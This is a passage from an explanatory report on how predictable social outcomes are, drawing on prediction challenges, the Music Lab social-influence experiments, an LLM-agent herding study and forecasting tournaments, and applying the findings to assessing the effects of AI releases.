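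The survey also recorded some facts too crudely. When Hennessey was 9, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview she described a mother who ignored her, fought with her and sometimes threw her out of the house. In the survey data, she looked the same as children whose mothers were merely distant. The model predicted a grade point average of 2.71, and she reported 1.25.

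These stories are plausible, but they don't show how much of the error each kind of gap causes. The families already knew how things had turned out, and people can usually find an explanation for a surprise afterwards. Some children lose a parent and still do well at school, so a model given data on such events would still make mistakes. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

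Adding questions to a survey can lower the irreducible error, but it raises the reducible error by making the average outcome for each kind of person harder to learn. For example, 11 yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible combinations of answers. The Challenge provided outcomes for 2,121 families to learn from, or about one per combination, which is too few to estimate an average reliably.

Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the patterns are simple, for instance that each variable affects the outcome only on its own or in combination with one other. But even with 1,000 variables, Lundberg and colleagues count 500,500 quantities that such a model might need to estimate, far too many for data on a few thousand families. A country's administrative records cover many more people, and a more recent challenge tested whether using them improves predictions.

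### A challenge with an estimated ceiling

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on PreFer, a 2024 contest to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023, using data up to the end of 2020. The contest involved 147 researchers.

The teams worked with a survey and the Dutch government's registers. The survey asked about health, values, relationships and plans for children, and outcomes were known for 1,382 people. The registers cover the whole population and include income, education, housing and family ties, in many cases going back to the mid-1990s. Data on about four million people were available for training the register models. Forty-one teams submitted 69 models for the survey, and a smaller group submitted 11 for the registers.

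Only 15% of the people in the register data had a child in those three years, so a model could be right 85% of the time by predicting that nobody would. The organisers therefore scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the model correctly identified. Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. The formula is

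$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for perfect predictions and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does. A model that identifies none of the people who have children scores 0, however often it is right about those who don't.

The best register model had a recall of 64% and a precision of 55%, for an F1 of 0.59. Among 1,000 typical people, about 150 would have a child. The model would identify 96 of them, miss 54 and wrongly predict a child for nearly 80 others. The best survey model had a similar recall, 66%, but a precision of 91% and an F1 of 0.76.

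The two scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey had a child and F1 tends to be higher for more common outcomes. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey data to match the registers, the survey score fell to 0.63. The survey model still predicted better when they compared the two models on the same people.

Much of the survey's advantage over the registers came from asking people whether and when they wanted children. A formula that used only these answers scored 0.64, and just 38% of the survey models beat it. A formula based on age, sex, education, partnership and existing children scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers.

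Sivak and colleagues then estimated how accurate a forecast could be, given the role of chance in conception and pregnancy. Suppose a couple has a 10% chance each month of conceiving a child who will be born alive. To have the child within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months, and about 6% of such couples won't. Even someone who knew all about these couples' plans and monthly chances could not predict which of them would fail to conceive in time.

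To estimate the effect of such luck on F1, the researchers simulated a population in which each person had the age, partnership status and intentions of a real woman from the survey. People with a partner who wanted a child within three years started trying at once. The simulation randomly determined when they conceived and whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth, using rates from medical research. People without a partner had no children, and partnered people who didn't want a child had one only if contraception failed.

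Finally, the researchers fitted a simple formula to part of the simulated population and tested it on the rest. The formula used all three facts that affected births in the simulation, so its errors could come only from chance. When failed contraception caused 1% of births, F1 was 0.94 for a population like the survey's and 0.96 for one like the registers'. When it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, F1 fell to 0.86 and 0.88, respectively.

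Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling may be lower. Simulated couples never separate or change their minds, and the simulation leaves out chance events at work or in relationships that affect whether people have children. But some of what the simulation treats as luck may depend on genes or health, which better data could capture.

The simulated figures may also overstate the predictive ceiling for the real data. The formula used everyone's true intentions, but a survey answer from 2020 may have been vague, or out of date by 2022. The real ceiling may therefore be anywhere between the best score so far and the simulated figure.

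Even so, the simulation shows why low accuracy alone does not prove that prediction has reached its limit. The best PreFer survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score, and simulated luck accounts for only 0.06 to 0.14 of that. For the registers, luck accounts for 0.04 to 0.12 of a 0.41 shortfall. Better information or methods might close part of the remaining gap, even though the PreFer teams reached similar scores with very different methods. However, some of the gap may come from kinds of chance that the simulation left out.

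### More data and newer methods

Forecasts may still be improvable, but the obvious ways to improve them have helped little so far. When Sivak and colleagues trained the best register model on about as many people as the survey included, it scored 0.50. When they trained it on about four million people, it scored 0.59, and most of the gain came from the first 100,000. The survey models improved little when trained on more than about 1,000 people.

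Matthew Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge, told Maffeo and Rudin in an interview that going from four variables to about 13,000 had also brought only a small gain there, so he doubted that one more variable would make a huge difference. He was less sure about the effect of adding families. With a million times more, he said, "who knows?" PreFer provides a partial answer because its registers had almost two thousand times as many people to learn from, though it involved a different outcome.

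Newer kinds of model have not yet done better than older ones. A standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees won both parts of PreFer. On the register data, two teams tried methods designed for long, detailed histories. One trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on coded sequences of life events. The other fine-tuned a large language model on written accounts of people's lives. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner's 0.59.

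Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Book of Life approach* that a language model might help because it can use text. Text can easily describe a history such as leaving home, living alone for six months and then moving in with a partner who has a history of her own. Such a history has no natural place in a table with one row per person, which most statistical methods need. They wrote software that turned the Dutch registers into more than 100 million "books of life", each about three pages long, covering four million people. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence so far that the approach works.

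The contest took place in 2024 and each team could submit only one register model, so the results do not show what the language models of late 2026 could do with the same records. Those models might find patterns that the earlier ones missed. But they would still have to infer from tax and housing records whether a couple wants a child, whereas survey participants answered that question directly.

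Combining the PreFer models did not help either. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Combining the survey and register data was more useful. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the best survey model as an extra variable, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data.

Information about people's plans may therefore be more useful than a much larger set of records about their past. This supports surveying managers about their plans for a new AI model. Their answers would probably be less reliable than people's answers about having children, though, because a manager may not yet know what the model can do.

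### From individuals to totals

Prediction challenges test whether forecasters can tell who will experience an outcome. For a frontier model, the equivalent is predicting which users will become dependent on it or which workers will lose their jobs. The evidence suggests that developers will do this poorly, especially when the harm is rare.

Suppose a chatbot will harm 1% of its million users, and its developer can predict which ones as accurately as the best register model predicted who would have a child. The developer would correctly flag 64% of the users who will be harmed and wrongly flag 9% of the others. That is 6,400 correct warnings and about 89,000 false ones, so only about one flagged user in 15 would be harmed. The developer could offer all the flagged users mild protection, such as a reminder to take breaks, but it could hardly justify closing their accounts.

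An AI model's effect on people may be easier to predict than their outcomes. If an AI tutor raised every student's grade average by 0.1, each student's grades would be as hard to predict as before, but the tutor's effect would be the same for all of them. A low R² for an outcome therefore doesn't show that an AI model's effect on that outcome is unpredictable.

Many decisions about releasing a model depend on how many people it will harm, not on which ones. If each of a million users has a 1% risk, the expected number of cases is 10,000. How far the actual number is likely to be from this depends on whether the users' outcomes are linked. Let N be the number of users, p the risk to each, and ρ the correlation between any two users' outcomes. The standard deviation, which measures the typical gap between the actual and expected number, is

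$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

If the cases are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation is about 100, so the total will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. But a million users form about 500 billion pairs, and even a tiny correlation in each pair has a large effect on the total:

| Correlation between two users | Second user's risk if the first comes to harm | Typical error in the total |
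|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 0.000001 | 1.0001% | 140 |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99% | 10,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice in a small study, but it makes the typical error as large as the expected total. Suppose there is an even chance that the chatbot has a flaw that gives each user a 2% risk, and that without the flaw there is no risk. Each user's overall risk is still 1%, and the correlation between users is about 0.01. But the total will be either zero or about 20,000, so the forecast of 10,000 will be off by about 10,000 in either case.

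Having more users does not solve the problem. With 100 million users and the same correlation, the expected total is a million cases, and the typical error is also about a million. If the cases were independent, the error would be about 1,000.

Links within small groups of people matter much less. In the Dutch registers, partners' outcomes are strongly correlated because couples usually have children together. Suppose about 880,000 of the 5.9 million people are expected to have a child. If everyone's outcomes were independent, the forecast total would typically be off by about 870. Even if everyone belonged to a couple whose outcomes always matched, the error would rise only to about 1,200. A recession could change the total much more, because it could lead many couples to postpone having children at the same time.

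With frontier models, correlation on this scale can come from chatbot updates and social influence. It can also come from employers in the same industry, who may all respond to a new model by cutting the same kind of job.

Forecasters can predict a total accurately only if individual outcomes are weakly correlated and they have a good estimate of the average risk. With a million independent users, random variation would be negligible, but if the true risk were 1.5% instead of the assumed 1%, there would be about 15,000 cases instead of 10,000. Prediction challenges cannot show how well forecasters estimate such averages for a whole society, because they score predictions about individuals rather than national trends.

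## Parallel-world experiments: what social influence does to predictability

Prediction challenges cannot settle how much of a forecast's error is irreducible, because each life happens only once. Successful products raise the same difficulty. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book before it sold millions of copies. The publishers may have misjudged what readers wanted, or the book may have succeeded by luck, and the sales figures fit both explanations.

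*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes a thought experiment that would settle why the book succeeded, in which the world returns to the day of its release and history reruns many times. If the book succeeded every time, its qualities would explain its success, but if it flopped in some reruns, luck played a part. Because every rerun starts from the same state, knowing more about that state can't help a forecaster predict how the outcomes will differ, so those differences are irreducible error.

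### Music Lab

Researchers can build a small market and run several copies of it side by side, which nobody can do with a real one such as the book trade. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and ran two experiments. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked, rate them and download them.

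In each experiment, Salganik and colleagues randomly assigned every participant to one of nine separate "worlds". About 1,400 people went into an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. About 700 went into each of eight influence worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the influence worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top.

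The counts affected what people listened to. In the first experiment, participants in the influence worlds had about a 20% chance of listening to their world's most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. With the ranked list, the chances were almost 50% and 5%.

To measure how far the worlds diverged, the researchers compared each song's market share, meaning its share of all downloads in a world. Write m with subscripts i and j for the share of song i in world j, W for the number of worlds and S for the number of songs. The unpredictability of a song, u, is the average difference in its share between two worlds, taken over all pairs. The unpredictability of the whole market, U, is the average over all songs:

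$$u_i = \frac{\sum_{j<k}|m_{ij}-m_{ik}|}{W(W-1)/2}, \qquad U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}u_i$$

Suppose a song wins 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 11% in a third. The three pairs of worlds differ by 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so u, the average difference, is 6 points. The best single forecast for all three worlds is 5%, which is off by 3 points on average. For any single forecast, the errors in two worlds add up to at least the difference between the song's shares in those worlds, so the average error across all the worlds is at least half of u.

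Even without social influence, two groups of 700 people would download slightly different songs by chance. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times and calculated U for each split. In both experiments, U was higher in the influence worlds than in these splits. It was also about 50% higher with the ranked list than with the grid, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

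The independent world also gave a measure of each song's appeal, because people there could not copy each other. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in the influence worlds and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the most appealing songs varied the most, so it was easier to predict failure than the size of a success.

Salganik and Watts later calculated how much a market test would have helped an executive forecast the songs' shares in a world with the ranked list. Guessing that all 48 songs would do equally well gives errors that add up to 0.77, where the worst possible total is 2. Using the songs' shares in the independent world as the forecast reduces the total by only 16%, to 0.65. This test was nearly ideal, since few companies can try a product on 1,400 typical customers who don't know what anyone else thinks of it,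 but most of the error remained.

Each world contained different people, so someone who knew the tastes of the first arrivals in each might have predicted some of the differences, but no forecaster has that information before a launch. Salganik and colleagues also expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention.

### What stayed the same across worlds

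Seeing other people's choices changed which songs people downloaded much more than how many they downloaded. In the first experiment, people downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each in the influence worlds and 1.1 in the independent world. In the second, the averages were 1.4 and 1.5. But the participants came through advertisements and emails, so the design left out how influence can also change the total by leading users to bring in their friends.

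Inequality between songs was also fairly stable across worlds with the same display. The Gini coefficient measures this inequality, and is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 when one song has them all. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the eight with the ranked list. Someone who knew how the website displayed the songs could have predicted roughly how concentrated downloads would become.

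For their 2009 paper, Salganik and Watts repeated the ranked-list experiment with 2,930 people, who were older, more often male and more international than the earlier participants. They used two influence worlds and one independent world. Inequality in the influence worlds was about the same as before, but different songs did well. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier ranked-list worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two new influence worlds.

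The new participants each listened to twice as many songs, and success was somewhat more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening prevented appealing songs from going unnoticed. A market test also reduced the forecast error more, by 38%.

Results from one audience were almost useless for predicting the other. Using the shares from an influence world in the repeat experiment to forecast shares in the earlier experiment reduced the error by 2%, and forecasting in the other direction increased it by 3%. Salganik and Watts call these figures suggestive because they had not designed the experiments for this purpose. But the figures give developers reason to doubt that a product's success in one country will show them what will happen in the next.

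### False popularity and self-correction

Music Lab's early leads arose by chance. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of a false lead in *Leading the Herd Astray*. They let popularity build up in two worlds and then reversed the counts, so that new participants saw the least popular song at the top of the list with the highest count and the most popular at the bottom with the lowest. The reversal weakened the link between appeal and popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

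But such a lead may not last. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives an example in which only 15% of people would choose option A over option B on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to pick A. If later people give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of the second group choose A. If that group is as large as the first, A's overall share falls to 75%, and only 45% of the third group choose it. A keeps its lead permanently only if influence is strong enough that, at some point, new people choose A at least as often as earlier people did.

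Correction can be very slow even when influence is below that level. Let w be the weight that people give to the crowd and n the number of choices so far. The gap between A's overall share and the 15% it would get on its own then shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$n^{-(1-w)}$$

With equal weights, w is 0.5 and halving the gap takes four times as many choices. If w is 0.9, it takes about a thousand times as many, and the product may be obsolete by then.

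Van de Rijt reanalysed several well-known experiments and found that influence was too weak in all of them to keep a worse option ahead. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. They repeated a wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone before them had given it, but only 9% of the time when one earlier person had given the right answer.

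Van de Rijt split the downloads in each Music Lab influence world into an earlier and a later half, and compared the song ranking in each half with the ranking by appeal. The later half was closer to the ranking by appeal in 15 of the 16 worlds. With the grid, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to about 0.77, almost as high as the 0.79 that independent choices would have produced. With the ranked list, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66, still below the 0.75 expected from independent choices. In the one world that didn't move closer, another song stayed ahead of the song that finished first in the other seven worlds with the same layout.

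The better songs recovered even after the 2008 experiment reversed the download counts. Later participants downloaded the song that was most popular before the reversal more often than the one that was least popular, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

These findings can be reconciled with the original study, in which U levelled off and Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would have changed little. U measures differences in market share over the whole experiment, including the early downloads, while van de Rijt compared rankings in separate halves. Songs can move towards the right order while their market shares still differ greatly between worlds. The reanalysis is therefore more encouraging for forecasting which product will lead than for forecasting how many people will use it.

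Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment in which longer sequences of people chose between pairs of pictures, song fragments or texts. In every trial, the option that people preferred without seeing others' choices eventually took the lead. But the argument applies only when influence comes from knowing what others chose. It doesn't cover products that become more useful as more people adopt them, options that are hard to find unless they are popular, or groups that punish dissent.

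For these reasons, the argument does not apply to many AI products. A popular coding assistant attracts more add-ons and tutorials, which make it more useful. An employer may buy one chatbot for the whole staff, so employees who would prefer another never try it. A poor product with an early lead could last much longer in these markets than a poor song did in Music Lab.

### Which party takes which side

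Self-correction also requires people's own preferences to be strong enough to pull them away from the crowd, and on a new political question they may not be. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, ran two parallel-world experiments on political opinions with 4,581 participants. Democrats and Republicans divided much more sharply when they could see what others thought than in a control group where they could not.

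Republicans could support a position and Democrats oppose it in one world, with the sides reversed in another, and predictability was lower where divisions were larger. These reversals undercut an explanation based on the parties' deeper values, which an observer of a single world might have offered. According to SciTechDaily, Macy said that people might listen to opponents more if they learned that "the two parties could just as easily have switched sides".

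Established issues probably behave differently, because voters already know where their party stands. If the parties have not yet settled their positions on a use of AI, however, a forecaster may be able to predict that they will divide over it but not which side each will take.

### Language-model agents in the same experiment

Language models can now act as agents that choose products, rank options and judge each other's work, so they too can copy earlier choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reports a rerun of Music Lab with 168,480 agents from 13 models. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 influence worlds of 720. Half of the influence worlds had weak influence, with visible counts and songs in random order, and the other half had strong influence, with the most recommended songs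 at the top.

The researchers gave each agent an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The next agent in that world then saw the updated counts.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far influence moved the agents away from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write p for a song's share of recommendations in an influence world and q for its share in the independent world. The divergence is the sum over all songs:

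$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Divergence is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds. On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when influence was weak, and about four times when it was strong.

The divergence grows faster than the shift in shares, so these ratios don't mean that influence changed nine or four times as many choices. If two songs would share recommendations equally without influence, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and a 90–10 split gives 0.37. The second split is four times as far from equality, but its divergence is 18 times as large. The differences in U were smaller. U was more than twice the human level for models that answer directly and modestly above it for reasoning models, which work through a problem first.

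More capable models were less prone to herding. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, the least capable model, diverged more than eight times as much. The frontier models of late 2026 might herd even less, but the experiment did not include them. Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, discussion between agents and rewards for agreement could make herding worse.

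The agents corrected themselves less reliably than people did. Under strong influence, their later recommendations moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and the average change was close to zero. Longer runs might have shown more correction.

The comparison with people is rough. People listened to music and chose songs to keep, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. People could also sample as many songs as they liked, while each agent had to assess exactly four. When agents could assess twelve, both divergence and unpredictability fell, much as success was more predictable among people who listened to more songs. Each population of agents also ran on a single model, and varied descriptions may not make copies of one model as diverse as a group of people.

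People tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Some of the human herding with the ranked list therefore probably came from the layout rather than the counts, which may hide part of the contrast between people and models. Hashemi and colleagues say only a matched experiment with people could show how much of the overall difference comes from the agents themselves.

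These results give developers reason for caution about forecasting a release by simulating a society of agents and rerunning it many times. Even without social influence, the agents concentrated their recommendations much more than people did (an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.19). A simulation built on such agents could be wrong about both the likely winners and the degree of uncertainty.

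### How far rich data can go

Music Lab gave forecasters little to work with apart from the songs' appeal. Twitter offered far more data, and Martin and colleagues used it to find out how well one can predict the number of times users will share a post. Their version of the predictive ceiling depends on skill, Q, which means any stable quality of the post or its author. The fraction of the variation in success, S, that remains among posts of equal skill is

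$$F = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2$$

where R² is the ceiling.

The researchers collected 852 million posts with links from February 2015, trained models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Information about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how widely the author's earlier posts had spread raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with complete information. Past success alone did almost as well as all the other measures together.

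The best forecast made in advance therefore left more than half of the variation unexplained. To find out how much better a forecast could be, Martin and colleagues simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. Each post had an infectiousness, defined as the average number of further users each sharer passed it to.

When all posts were equally infectious and the forecaster knew everything about the starting conditions, the ceiling on R² was 0.93. The cascades differed only in who posted first, so the forecaster's whole advantage came from knowing that. When infectiousness varied between posts by about 15% of its average, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew exactly how infectious each post was. Martin and colleagues think the ceiling fell because the more infectious posts produced larger cascades, whose sizes also varied more.

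Small errors in estimating a post's quality also lowered the limit. In one set of simulations, the limit was 0.8 when estimates of infectiousness were typically off by 20%, and below 0.6 when they were off by 30%. A developer could hardly estimate the appeal of a new use of AI that precisely before a release.

The exact figures depend on a simple model of how posts spread, which leaves out features of real networks such as tight groups of friends. Martin and colleagues still concluded that their accuracy was close to the realistic limits for Twitter, and that the limits were probably lower in areas with poorer data.

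### Why watching the start helps

All the Twitter forecasts were ex ante. A mid-course prediction, like that of a film's earnings after its opening weekend, can be much more accurate. Let X be the information available at the start, Y the final outcome and Z a record of what happens early on. Then

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)] \le E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$$

Adding the early record, Z, can reduce the irreducible error but never increase it. The reduction is largest when early luck has lasting effects, because Z then contains the luck that nobody could have known about in advance.

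A simple model shows how large the gain can be. Two equally good apps start with one user each, and every new user copies a randomly chosen earlier user. In the long run, each app's share is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%, so the highest possible R² for a forecast made before any new users join is zero. After n new users have joined, the highest possible R² for a forecast of the final share is n/(n + 2), which reaches 0.90 at 18 new users.

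Hashemi and colleagues tested early choices as a predictor in their own data and in the original Music Lab data. They calculated how well each song's popularity among the first 30 choosers in a world matched its popularity among later ones, and compared this with how well appeal matched popularity. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| Population | Influence | Correlation of appeal with popularity | Correlation of first 30 choosers with later ones |
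|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Among people, early choices predicted later popularity better than appeal did only when social influence was strong. Thirty people made only about 35 to 40 downloads in total, a tiny sample for 48 songs, so under weak influence their choices were mostly noise. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations, which may partly explain their higher scores. A forecaster who watches a release should therefore keep using pre-release evidence, and give the early data more weight as the number of users grows and signs of copying appear.

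A mid-course prediction may become accurate only when the outcome is already hard to change. In the two-app model, if the apps are tied with 20 users in total, persuading two more people to join one of them raises its expected final share from 50% to about 55%. If they are tied with 2,000 users in total, the same increase takes 200 more people. This matters for designing release stages, because a developer that waits for a confident forecast may miss the period when the outcome is easiest to change.

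### Which effects of AI resemble these markets

The experiments apply most directly when people choose between similar options, can see what others chose and find it hard to judge quality themselves. Outcomes of this kind probably include which companion app becomes popular, whether students come to use a chatbot mainly for explanations or for finished homework, and whether colleagues accept AI-written messages or find them rude. Pre-release tests may identify products and uses that are likely to fail, but they will be much less informative about which of the plausible ones will succeed.

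How much this matters for an assessment depends on how much the options differ. Suppose two companion apps compete for a million users, and assessors know that one harms 0.5% of its users and the other 2%. If the safer app wins 90% of the market, about 6,500 people are harmed. If the riskier one does, about 18,500 are. Even knowing both risks exactly, the assessors cannot say which total to expect, because which app wins affects many users at once, like the hidden flaw in the earlier example of correlated outcomes. If both apps harmed 1% of users, the total would be about 10,000 whichever one won.

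Social influence does not affect tests of what a model can do or how it replies to a given set of messages. It should also matter less when users can check quality quickly. A programmer who sees that an assistant's code keeps failing has a strong reason to ignore its popularity.

The total number of users may be easy or hard to forecast, depending on how people come to use the model. If most people get it through their employer or an update to their phone, the total depends on a few decisions that an assessor can ask about. If most hear of it from friends, a forecast of the total is as sensitive to small errors as a forecast of the number of cases in an epidemic.

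Developers also have some control over how strongly users copy each other. A company that lets users share tools built on its model can list them by popularity, or it can vary the order and hide the counts. In Music Lab, the ranked list made success more unequal and probably less predictable, so displaying popularity less prominently might make the spread of new uses easier to forecast.

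## Forecasts of societal change, including AI's effects, checked against outcomes

Totals and averages, such as an unemployment rate or a country's average life satisfaction, could be much easier to forecast than one teenager's grades or one song's downloads. Researchers can test this by collecting forecasts and later comparing them with what happened.

### Twelve American trends in the first year of the pandemic

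*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) compared forecasts of twelve monthly measures of American society with outcomes. The measures were life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarisation, and several kinds of racial bias and gender stereotype. In the first tournament, 86 teams of social scientists used data from January 2017 onward to forecast measures of their choice for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams had six more months of data and forecast November 2020 to April 2021.

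The organisers chose trends that existing theories linked to epidemics or isolation, so the pandemic was a hard test of those theories. A developer assessing a frontier model is in a similar position, because the long record of ordinary years contains no comparable disturbance.

To compare measures with different units, the organisers scored each forecast by its mean absolute scaled error:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average error of the forecasts}}{\text{average change from one month to the next in the past data}}$$

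If support for a party usually changes by one point a month and a team's forecasts miss by three points on average, its MASE is 3. In the first tournament, the average score ranged from about 1 for the easiest measure to almost 6 for the hardest. Scores above 1 are understandable because the teams had to forecast up to a year ahead during a pandemic, while MASE compares their errors with typical one-month changes in calmer times.

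Simple methods given the same task make a fairer comparison. The organisers used three: the historical average, a random walk that starts from the latest value, and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three on only one of the twelve measures, openly stated stereotypes about gender and careers, and in the second they did so on five. Beating all three is a strict test, since a forecaster who relied on a simple method would have to choose one in advance. The scientists beat the average of the three methods on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. But even the five best forecasts for each measure had larger errors than the straight line about half the time.

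The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public. The scientists were more accurate on four measures and no better on the other eight.

Many teams stayed close to the latest figures and expected too little change. Their errors were larger in the first six months (a MASE of 3.16) than in the last six (2.59), although forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead. Several measures had jumped when the pandemic began and later drifted back towards normal, which made forecasts that had assumed no change more accurate. An assessor can't count on a similar return to normal after a model's release, because people may keep using the model.

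Among teams that entered both tournaments, the forecast error for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 once they had seen data from the pandemic's first months. Newly recruited teams did just as well, so the improvement apparently came from the newer data and not from the feedback the original teams had received on their earlier mistakes.

The more accurate teams used past data instead of relying on theory or intuition alone, and they preferred simple statistical models to complex ones. They were also more likely to include someone who had published on the topic or entered a forecasting tournament before. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and adding assumptions about the course of the pandemic didn't significantly help. Together, the teams' strategies and characteristics accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of measure did. Measures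 that had been volatile in the past tended to be harder to forecast. Party support was among the hardest even though the data came from good national polls, so poor measurement doesn't explain this pattern.

The tournaments covered one country in one very unusual year, and the scientists might do better in normal times. The tournaments also don't show how well anyone could have predicted the trends. The scientists did little better than simple baselines, which could mean that the trends were close to unpredictable or that the theories were poor. The Forecasting Collaborative offers reasons to suspect the theories. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, often in controlled settings, and the effects they find may be smaller or absent in a whole society.

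### Political experts and superforecasters

These results are consistent with earlier research on expert forecasting. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to collect forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that simple extrapolation was generally more accurate than the experts.

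In his later tournaments, Tetlock identified a small group of consistently better forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, superforecasters beat even the combined forecast of a crowd, but they are rare, and their ability doesn't necessarily carry over to other fields.

Forecasters usually build their track records on precise, short-term questions, such as whether two countries will sign a treaty by June. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who are well calibrated on such questions may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones. It cites a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would reach various milestones, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'.

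### What forecasters expected of AI

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts, including some about AI, from 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have been resolved so far.

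AI advanced much faster than the participants expected. On three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the results that AI achieved an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because faster progress in the same underlying models would have raised all four scores.

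The participants also overestimated some technologies. Their median forecasts for 2024 had machines removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, and green hydrogen costing far less than it did. Unlike AI benchmarks, which need only a model and a set of questions, those technologies depend on someone building expensive plants.

Individual participants were no more accurate than an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not occur. An algorithm that never predicts a surprise scores well on such questions, but it would be useless to an assessor whose main concern is a rare, severe harm.

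A later survey separates forecasts of capability from forecasts of what would follow. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people how AI would develop during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the outcomes:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
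| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

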